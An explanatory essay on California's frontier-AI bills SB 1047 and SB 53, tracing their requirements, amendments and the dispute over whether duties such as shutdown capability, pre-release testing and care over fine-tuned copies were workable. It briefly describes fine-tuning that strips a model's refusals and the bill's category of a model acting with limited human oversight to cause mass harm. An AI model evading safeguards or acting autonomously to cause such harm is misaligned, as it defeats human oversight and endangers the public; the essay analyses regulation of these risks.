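# Were California's frontier AI safety duties workable? The disputes over SB 1047 and SB 53

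## What the two California bills required and whom they covered

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that relies mainly on disclosure.

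SB 1047 would have applied to companies that used more than $100 million worth of computing power to train a single model. It would have required them to test the model before release, be able to switch it off, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified copies of it caused mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. Many developers, investors and open-source advocates said nobody could meet these duties. Supporters answered that the leading companies already claimed to do much of what the bill required. Much of the dispute depends on how companies build and distribute these models.

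### How developers build, release and modify a large model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, software runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The model's abilities come from training rather than from hand-written rules, so a developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

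Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single calculations such as an addition or multiplication. Both bills set their threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. That figure is a total for the whole run, though press coverage sometimes gave it as a speed. SB 1047 also had rules for "computing clusters", meaning data centres capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

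Once a model is ready, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it monitor use, block accounts and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines, which makes the model "open-weight" (people in the 2024 debate usually said "open source"). The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models. The company said that people had downloaded Llama 3 about 20 million times within four months of its release in April 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

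People who have a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model on additional data, perhaps to improve its legal drafting or remove its refusals. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing that June, illustrated the difference with rough figures. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee took to be roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data.

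### The two bills from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
| 5 June 2024 | Amendments add the $100 million floor and narrow the shutdown duty |
| 20 June 2024 | Amendments remove the "limited duty exemption" |
| 19 August 2024 | Amendments soften the legal standard and drop a planned regulator |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16, and the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9 |
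| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59 to 7, and the Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 29 to 8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The votes and dates come from the legislative histories in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The FastDemocracy history lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 in under seven months, so a critic's objection that was fair in April could be out of date by August.

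Until June, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that performed about as well on benchmarks the text did not define, with no minimum cost. Wiener then added a cost floor. *Wiener*, a report in the newsletter Transformer, quotes him as saying that he was "not looking to cover startups". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes how the same round of amendments began to address open-source developers' worries about shutdown. Later that month, the Assembly's privacy committee removed the limited duty exemption, which had let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. Wiener accepted the deletion at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript.

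The August amendments were the largest concession to industry, and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the main changes. Legislators removed the criminal penalty for perjury and dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law. A company meets it by doing what a careful company would do in the same position, even if harm follows. The amendments also exempted anyone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million, and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat.

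In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people would use them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The official print, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and the fuller copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an online archive of AI laws, give the final wording. A developer's main duties under it were these:

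- **Cybersecurity.** Before training began, the developer had to put in place reasonable protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by well-resourced attackers.
- **Full shutdown.** Also before training, it had to have the means to stop promptly the training of the model and the operation of every copy it controlled.
- **Safety and security protocol.** It had to write and follow a plan covering safeguards, testing and the conditions for a shutdown, specific enough for an outsider to check, and publish a redacted version.
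- **Assessment before release.** It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and keep records that would let others repeat the tests.
- **Ban on release at unreasonable risk.** It could not release the model, or use it beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such a harm.
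- **Audits.** From 1 January 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- **Incident reports.** It had to tell the state Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning of it.

These duties under SB 1047 differed in strictness. Developers would have had to be able to shut down their models, and reasonable efforts to gain that ability would not have been enough. For the safeguards meant to prevent critical harm, the bill required only reasonable care. Critics who said it demanded a guarantee of safety overstated what the final text required.

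A senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance each year. The bill would have protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models to the state. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to record who their biggest customers were, assess whether those customers meant to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines involved.

The bill gave enforcement to the Attorney General, who could seek penalties for a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million cost threshold, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages or ask a court for an injunction, and the text did not require prior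 harm for an injunction.

### Which models, and which harms

SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate of what renting the necessary computing power would cost at market prices when training started, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing its lower spending. It excluded salaries and data. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold with approval from a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the dollar threshold would change only with inflation.

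In mid-2024, no model on the market reached this computing-power threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed. The two sides were therefore arguing about models that companies expected to build within a year or two, and neither could use an existing covered model to show what compliance with the bill would involve.

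SB 1047 set separate thresholds for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. If the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million but used less compute than that, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care over it. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* stressed that a person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties.

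The original developer's position in that last case is less clear. Read literally, the definition of a derivative excludes copies fine-tuned for under $10 million, which would be nearly all fine-tuned copies. But the developer's testing procedure still had to address the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size.

What the developer had to guard against was a "critical harm" that a covered model or derivative caused or materially enabled. The definition named three kinds:

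- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it, meaning one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

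A catch-all clause added other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook. It also excluded harm from a combination of programs if the model had not materially contributed to it. The bill did not cover deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs unless one of them caused a disaster on this scale, which was unlikely. It did not define "mass casualties" or "unreasonable risk", though much depended on the meaning of the second term.

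SB 53 is a transparency law. It requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Smaller developers above the same compute threshold have lighter duties, mainly to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state.

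### Three meanings of "unworkable"

By April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce was calling SB 1047's requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). Over the following months, that complaint and the broader one that the bill was unworkable came to cover three claims. Each needs different evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the others.

A duty can be technically impossible, meaning that no engineer knows how to do what it requires. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that promotes open AI development, made this argument about shutdown in an open letter quoted by Campus Technology. The group pointed out that once a third party has downloaded a model, the developer no longer controls it and cannot halt it. The engineering claim is correct, but it counts against SB 1047 only if the shutdown duty extended to downloaded copies, and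 the version that passed covered only those "controlled by a developer". A claim that a duty is technically impossible therefore has to be checked against both the technology and the wording of the bill at the time.

A company can also carry out every step a duty requires and still be unable to tell whether it has done enough. When CalChamber made its complaint, the bill required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" before it started training, which meant judging a model that did not yet exist. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, published a coalition's objection that cloud companies would have to predict what their customers intended to do. Under the final text, annual audits would have begun on 1 January 2026, but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules for them, so the first auditors might have had only general "best practices" to go on. The strength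 of such objections depends on how good the available tests are and how courts would apply a phrase like "reasonable care". Uncertainty alone does not make a duty unworkable, since doctors and bridge builders work under the same standard without knowing in advance what a jury would think of each decision.

The remaining claim is that compliance is possible but too costly or unattractive. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would push innovation overseas and hurt the open-source community. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the effect on innovation, especially open-source innovation. Both men were making predictions about money and behaviour, not claiming that the duties were impossible to perform, so the relevant evidence is what compliance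 costs and what companies do once a law is in force.

In practice these claims are hard to separate, because a company can often get out of an impossible duty by giving something up. Suppose a law did require a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model. A developer that released its weights for download could not comply, but it could switch to keeping them on its own servers and selling access. Its real objection would be to losing open release, a burden that would fall heavily on the researchers and small firms that build on free models. Similarly, a company that cannot satisfy itself through testing that a model is safe enough can hold the model back. Very little in SB 1047 was strictly impossible for a developer willing to do both. Whether the state should have put developers in that position is a harder question, which engineering evidence cannot settle.

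## The case that the duties could not be met

Many of SB 1047's opponents wanted to protect open release, so they would not have accepted giving it up to comply. Others had no plans to release model weights and objected that nobody yet knew how to test these systems properly, or that the federal government should regulate them. Most had a commercial interest in the outcome. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to comply, and IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) managed funds with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) mentions reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was developing a start-up.

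### Open-source developers and academics

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, sent the bill's authors a submission titled *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* on 29 April 2024. He argued that the maker of an AI model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, just as the maker of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. The comparison has some force because the same ability often serves good and bad ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who repair them and attackers who exploit them, and the developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Howard expected that if the law made toolmakers liable anyway, only big companies with well-funded legal teams would keep making such tools. He also thought AI would become less safe, because nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends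 on open-source software.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* cited the problem of downloaded copies in objecting to the spring text, which required a shutdown control covering a model and all its derivatives. The group noted that people had already uploaded more than 600 modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A limited duty exemption could spare a developer this requirement, but the Alliance thought few models, if any, would qualify. A developer had to decide whether the exemption applied before training the model, and the bill counted a model as hazardous if outside experts could make it so by fine-tuning. Since fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model, a developer could hardly rule that out.

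On this reading, compliance was technically impossible in the strict sense, because an open developer could neither perform the shutdown duty nor escape it. The Alliance said the bill seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, and asked legislators to limit developers' obligations to cases where they had control. The final text did this for shutdown but kept the developer's duty of care over modified copies. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the remaining worry in a comment collected in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, writing that open-source developers would take on "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model".

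Li objected to the shutdown duty for a different reason. In a *Fortune* commentary of 6 August, which CalChamber (2024) quotes at length, she argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared its developer might later delete it. In her view, university students and researchers would suffer most, because they have far less data and computing power than the big companies and learn by studying open-weight models. Her prediction is hard to reconcile with the Alliance's point, because if developers cannot reach downloaded copies, the people using those copies have no reason to fear a shutdown. The two objections are compatible only if developers responded to the law by building a remote off switch into published weights, or by no longer publishing them.

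Other academics called AI risk forecasting and "capability" assessment unscientific in a statement that CalChamber also quotes. The signers included faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students at seven University of California campuses, and researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California. By mid-September, 228 people had signed *Open Letter*, which asked for a veto. They included Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun, who signed as a New York University professor and was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source development, which he considered essential for AI safety research.

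Some open-source organisations criticised the bill more mildly. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported his goals and saw "significant room" to improve the bill. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that making developers more accountable was consistent with his company's earlier positions. He complained that legislators had pictured only large companies with products to sell. Public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models together, and a law written with Google in mind might suit them poorly.

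### Companies, trade bodies and members of Congress

The business groups objected first to the bill's wording. On 26 March, CalChamber (2024) and seven other associations wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the 20 March text. It required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a "reasonable margin for safety" and for later modification. The associations pointed out that nobody could say how close was too close, or how wide a margin was reasonable. They also called it a "catch-22" that developers had to judge a model safe before training it.

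Another of their objections, which drew less attention, was to the March text's requirement that developers report safety incidents. The text defined these to include events that could happen on anyone's computer, so a company that had published a model's weights would have to monitor every use of every copy to comply, which it cannot do.

Developers were also supposed to follow guidance from industry and standards bodies, much of which did not yet exist. The associations wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body, to finish its work. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, raised the same point in a letter to Wiener in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman accused the bill's drafters of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist".

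Representative Zoe Lofgren gave the fullest version of this argument in a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, was her party's senior member on the committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Without standardised evaluations, a developer could not say with confidence whether its system could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on guidance about that question. This also matters legally, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care would normally look at what the field expected of a careful company, and in 2024 the field had few settled expectations.

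Lofgren also objected that the bill would discourage open release. She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. She supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, so her letter is hard to dismiss as a defence of the industry against all regulation.

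The August amendments did not change Lofgren's mind. On 19 August, she and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat and a member of the House task force on AI, wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the amendments, particularly the new public reporting, but still called AI safety "an unsolved technical challenge" and thought there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

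CalChamber likewise said that the amendments did not address most of its core concerns. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, and the veto request that CalChamber (2024) and its allies sent Newsom on 6 September both compared the bill to a law that made engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around their product, and held them automatically liable if somebody did. The comparison exaggerates the bill, which by then required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and did not impose automatic liability. But the coalition also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not completely rule out that someone would later use it for a weapon of mass destruction.

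Courts deciding whether someone took reasonable care usually weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. For a harm as grave as a biological attack, even a very small chance could count against releasing a model, and no court had said how small a chance was acceptable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the *Open Letter*, predicted that companies' safest legal course would be to copy everyone else's precautions, so safety practices would stay as they were and anyone who tried a better method would be taking a legal risk.

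In its letter of 21 August on the amended bill, OpenAI (2024) did not name any duty that it would be unable to perform. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool of specialists. He preferred one set of federal rules to a patchwork of state laws and warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Google also raised the state's attractiveness to business, telling legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

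### Investors and start-ups

Investors worried mainly that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models. A company can estimate the cost of its own mistakes and insure against them, but the risk that somebody will misuse a model years after its release is much harder to price. In June, Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a founders' letter that about 140 AI start-ups signed. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the letter's argument that developers often cannot predict how people will use their models, so liability for unintended misuse could discourage investment. The founders also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, because the bill then required certifications under penalty of perjury.

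The most detailed investors' document is a 14-page letter of 2 August by Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz. He was answering a letter in which Wiener had defended the bill and accused the firm of misleading the public. Ramaswamy addressed the text as it stood between the June and August amendments, and three of his arguments bear on whether companies could comply:

- **Missing measures.** The bill required outside audits, but the field had no standard metrics for AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company would know what counted as passing.
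- **Undefined assurance.** Developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The text explained only that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Courts might settle the meaning in time, but companies would hold back in the meantime, during the years that mattered most for AI.
- **The shutdown switch.** Developers had to build in the ability to shut a model down before they started training. Ramaswamy thought it impractical to know at that stage whether a model would be covered, so everyone would have to build the switch. Hackers could then exploit it, much as they exploit back doors in encryption.

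Ramaswamy and Wiener also disagreed about which models the shutdown clause applied to. Wiener maintained that it applied only to models within the developer's control. Ramaswamy read the text as setting that limit for derivatives but not for covered models themselves, so the duty would have extended to an original model that anyone could download.

He argued that these burdens would help the largest companies, which already have plenty of lawyers. Start-ups spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire expensive outside counsel. Opponents disagreed about who would gain. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that a company would stay regulated forever if it trained a large model early, while a rival could escape the law entirely by training a similar model six months later, when cheaper computing had brought the cost below the threshold.

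The evidence that investment would leave California was thin. On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association, NVCA (2024), told the Assembly that the state's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020. That figure measures how much the state had to lose, but not how much the bill would have driven away. Ramaswamy and Lofgren both pointed to Meta's decision not to release a new model in the European Union because of its rules. Withholding a product from a market is a real response to regulation, but it is different from moving out. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote under the *Open Letter* that his company had begun moving its offices out of California in response to the bill.

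### The shared argument and the versions it addressed

Few opponents made every part of the case, but most of what they wrote fits into one argument:

1. A frontier model is a general-purpose tool, and its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it, especially after they modify it.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, change or stop the copies.
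3. No accepted test or standard can establish in advance that a model and its modified copies will not enable a catastrophe.
4. SB 1047 would hold the developer responsible for preventing such a catastrophe anyway, with heavy penalties if it failed.
5. A developer that publishes its weights therefore could not perform some of its duties, or could not know whether it had performed them.
6. Companies facing a liability they cannot measure or limit will stop publishing weights, leave California or stop building large models.

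On this argument, the bill would in practice end open release of the most capable models and leave a few large companies in control of them.

The first three premises are about technology, so amending the bill could not make them true or false. The fourth depends on the bill's wording, which kept changing, so it matters which version each critic had in mind. The table also shows which of the three meanings of "unworkable" each critic relied on: impossible, uncertain or too costly.

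| Critic | Date in 2024 | Text addressed | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber and allies | 26 March | 20 March version | Impossible; uncertain |
| Howard | 29 April | Spring version | Impossible; too costly |
| AI Alliance | Spring, undated | Version with the limited duty exemption | Impossible |
| Meta | June | June version | Uncertain |
| Y Combinator founders | June | Version with the perjury penalty | Uncertain; too costly |
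| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Between the June and August amendments | Uncertain; too costly |
| NVCA | 6 August | Partly the spring version | Impossible; too costly |
| Li | 6 August | Between the June and August amendments | Too costly |
| Lofgren | 7 August | Between the June and August amendments | Uncertain; too costly |
| OpenAI | 21 August | After the August amendments | Federal matter; too costly |
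| CalChamber and allies | 6 September | Bill as passed | Uncertain; too costly |

Most claims that compliance was impossible date from the spring. By late summer the critics were arguing mainly about uncertainty and cost, which suggests that the amendments had removed some of the duties that were easiest to attack. One exception was the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which on 22 August still described the requirements as "perhaps impossible to comply with" for open-source AI, without specifying which ones.

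The NVCA's August letter objected to text that was no longer in the bill. It quoted the requirement to exclude any "hazardous capability", which legislators had removed in June, and repeated parts of CalChamber's March letter almost word for word.

### The case for regulating uses instead of models

Most opponents said they would accept some regulation of AI, and many wanted it to cover the use of models but not their development. Anjney Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, took this view furthest in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, where he called for "zero liability at the model layer" and penalties only for malicious users. Howard suggested rules for particular settings, such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that he would welcome a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography.

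One reason for this approach is that the developer may not know what the user knows. A hospital that uses a model to read scans knows what can go wrong there, and a fraudster knows he intends fraud. In its March letter, CalChamber therefore placed responsibility on the user who intends the harm. It also considered a model's size a poor guide to danger, because a small model built for a malicious purpose may do more damage than a large one built responsibly. SB 1047 would not have covered the small model.

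Ramaswamy added that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so an AI-specific law would bring little benefit. Lofgren and Eshoo thought the government should control the physical tools needed to make such weapons. They also doubted that California could keep dangerous models away from its residents, because Californians could download weights published by a developer in another state.

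This argument is strong for everyday harms. A court can identify the company that used a biased hiring program, order it to pay damages and deter others. The argument is weaker for the disasters SB 1047 addressed. Someone prepared to kill thousands of people may not care about a prison sentence, and no defendant could pay for the damage. Controls on materials could still stop an attacker who needs a laboratory, but they would do little against one who needs only a computer. SB 1047 also covered harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where there might be no malicious user to punish. Midha considered it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue in this way, and his proposal to regulate only misuse depends on his being right.

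## The case that the duties were workable, and Anthropic's middle position

SB 1047's supporters thought its critics made the bill sound harsher than it was. Wiener argued this in two long replies, one to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July 2024 and one to Representative Lofgren on 11 August. The bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, argued the same. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it and campaign for it.

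Supporters said the bill required developers to take reasonable care but not to prove that a model was safe. It applied only to companies able to spend more than $100 million on computing power for a single model, and the leading ones had already promised to do testing similar to what the bill required. Supporters reasoned that a company claiming to keep such a promise could not also claim that it was impossible to keep.

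### Reasonable care instead of proof

In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, the sponsors pointed out that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law. The bill let developers choose how to secure a model and carry out a shutdown. The sponsors expected judges to decide whether a model had materially enabled a harm by asking whether the attacker could have done the same damage without it. For example, someone who used a chatbot to correct the English in a ransom note could have carried out the attack without it.

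In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), written on 7 August, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. A developer would need no licence or permit and would assess its own risks. Nor would it face strict liability, under which a developer must pay for a catastrophe however careful it was.

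Wiener told Y Combinator that its warning about prison was false. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who honestly predicted that a model was safe but turned out to be wrong would have committed no crime. He was right even before legislators removed the perjury clause in August.

Supporters, though, sometimes described the duties as lighter than the bill's text then made them. On the standard of care, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" when the professors and Wiener wrote on 7 and 11 August, and a developer's plan had to identify tests sufficient to provide it. On enforcement, Wiener had told the investors in July that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe. But the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the limit on penalties as one of the August changes, so the earlier text must have allowed penalties more broadly.

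The August wording did little to reduce uncertainty. The sponsors explained an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is circular and leaves the question to a court. Wiener's reply to Lofgren addressed the lack of standards more directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had published draft guidance on the misuse of large models in July, and the bill required developers to consider such guidance as it appeared. He added that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything. That is a reason to accept some uncertainty, but a company deciding whether to release a model would still have faced it.

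### Which developers would have had to comply

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's requirements as "not onerous". It cited the cost threshold and the limit on the shutdown duty, and pointed out that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

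The committee thought the duties light, but it was less sure that developers could meet them for modified copies, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". Under the text it was considering, the original developer remained responsible for any copy that others had fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train the smallest covered model. Far less fine-tuning than that can change how a model behaves. The committee proposed letting a state body revise the threshold from 2027, but this would only have postponed the problem, because solving it depends on whether safeguards can be made tamper-resistant. The committee also accepted a second of the critics' main technical points, CalChamber's "catch-22" objection, which was part of its reason for removing the limited duty exemption.

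Wiener told the investors that the bill did not apply to start-ups. The four professors wrote more cautiously that covered models would cost too much for all but the largest start-ups. A company could not have escaped the bill by moving its offices, because it would have applied to any developer doing business in California. Wiener recalled that people had also predicted companies would leave over the state's data privacy law. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, made the same point about their former employer, OpenAI, which had talked of leaving the European Union over its AI Act and had stayed.

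Imbue, an AI company that might later develop covered models, agreed with the supporters. It wrote that robust safety practices were compatible with staying competitive, and the sponsors quoted it on their campaign page, *Support for SB 1047*. But Imbue had not yet trained a covered model, so its claim was a forecast.

The cost threshold did not help a start-up whose product depended on someone else's open-weight model. Bengio (2024) discussed open release in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, a *Fortune* article of 15 August that replied to Fei-Fei Li and that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. He welcomed the limit that legislators had put on the shutdown duty so that open-source developers could comply. But he expected compliance to take serious work for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, and he thought it should. He gave the example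 of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its developer's terms of service forbade this, but nobody could recall the model.

Bengio was franker than Wiener, who maintained that the bill did nothing to stifle open release. Bengio accepted that a developer required to take real precautions before publishing a very capable model might sometimes conclude that it could not publish. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, so that the most reckless company did not decide for everyone.

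### What companies had promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included Google, Meta and OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, as well as Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The text, as copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), overlaps with part of the bill:

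| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release, including foreseeable misuse | Assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm |
| Written plan | Publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France | Write and follow a protocol, and publish a redacted version |
| Holding a model back | Do not develop or release it if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | Do not release it if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
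| Security | Robust controls for unreleased weights | Reasonable protection, including against well-resourced attackers |
| Modified copies | No specific promise | Reasonable care over derivatives |
| Shutdown | No promise | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls |
| Outside review | Consider independent evaluations "as appropriate" | Independent audit every year |
| Incidents | No promise to report them to a government | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |

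Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that developers had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at Seoul and in earlier promises to the White House. That is fair for testing, planning and holding back a dangerous model. But the companies had made no comparable promise about shutdown or modified copies, the issues that most worried open-source developers.

Many people inside the companies also thought the central duties were workable. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that on 9 September around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting the bill. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. The signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team working on controlling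 future, more capable systems.

Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* repeats the San Francisco Standard's count that 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Employees usually have little to gain from contradicting their employer in public, which makes them more credible than a company defending its own interests. However, the signers said only that testing and reasonable safeguards in general were feasible, which leaves open whether the audits and the duty over modified copies were too.

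### Whether a voluntary promise shows that a legal duty is workable

The Seoul commitments weaken some of the industry's objections. A company that promises to withhold a model if it cannot reduce the risks enough implies that it will be able to tell when that is the case. Meta made that promise in May, which made its June complaint about missing standards awkward, because it needed much the same standards to keep the promise.

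Even so, a company may keep a voluntary promise in good faith and still find the equivalent legal duty much harder to meet. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories also said their approaches might change with the science, and promised only to explain any changes publicly. A company that finds a commitment too difficult can therefore rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 1047 would also have let developers revise their protocols, but a court could have found that the revised version fell short of reasonable care.

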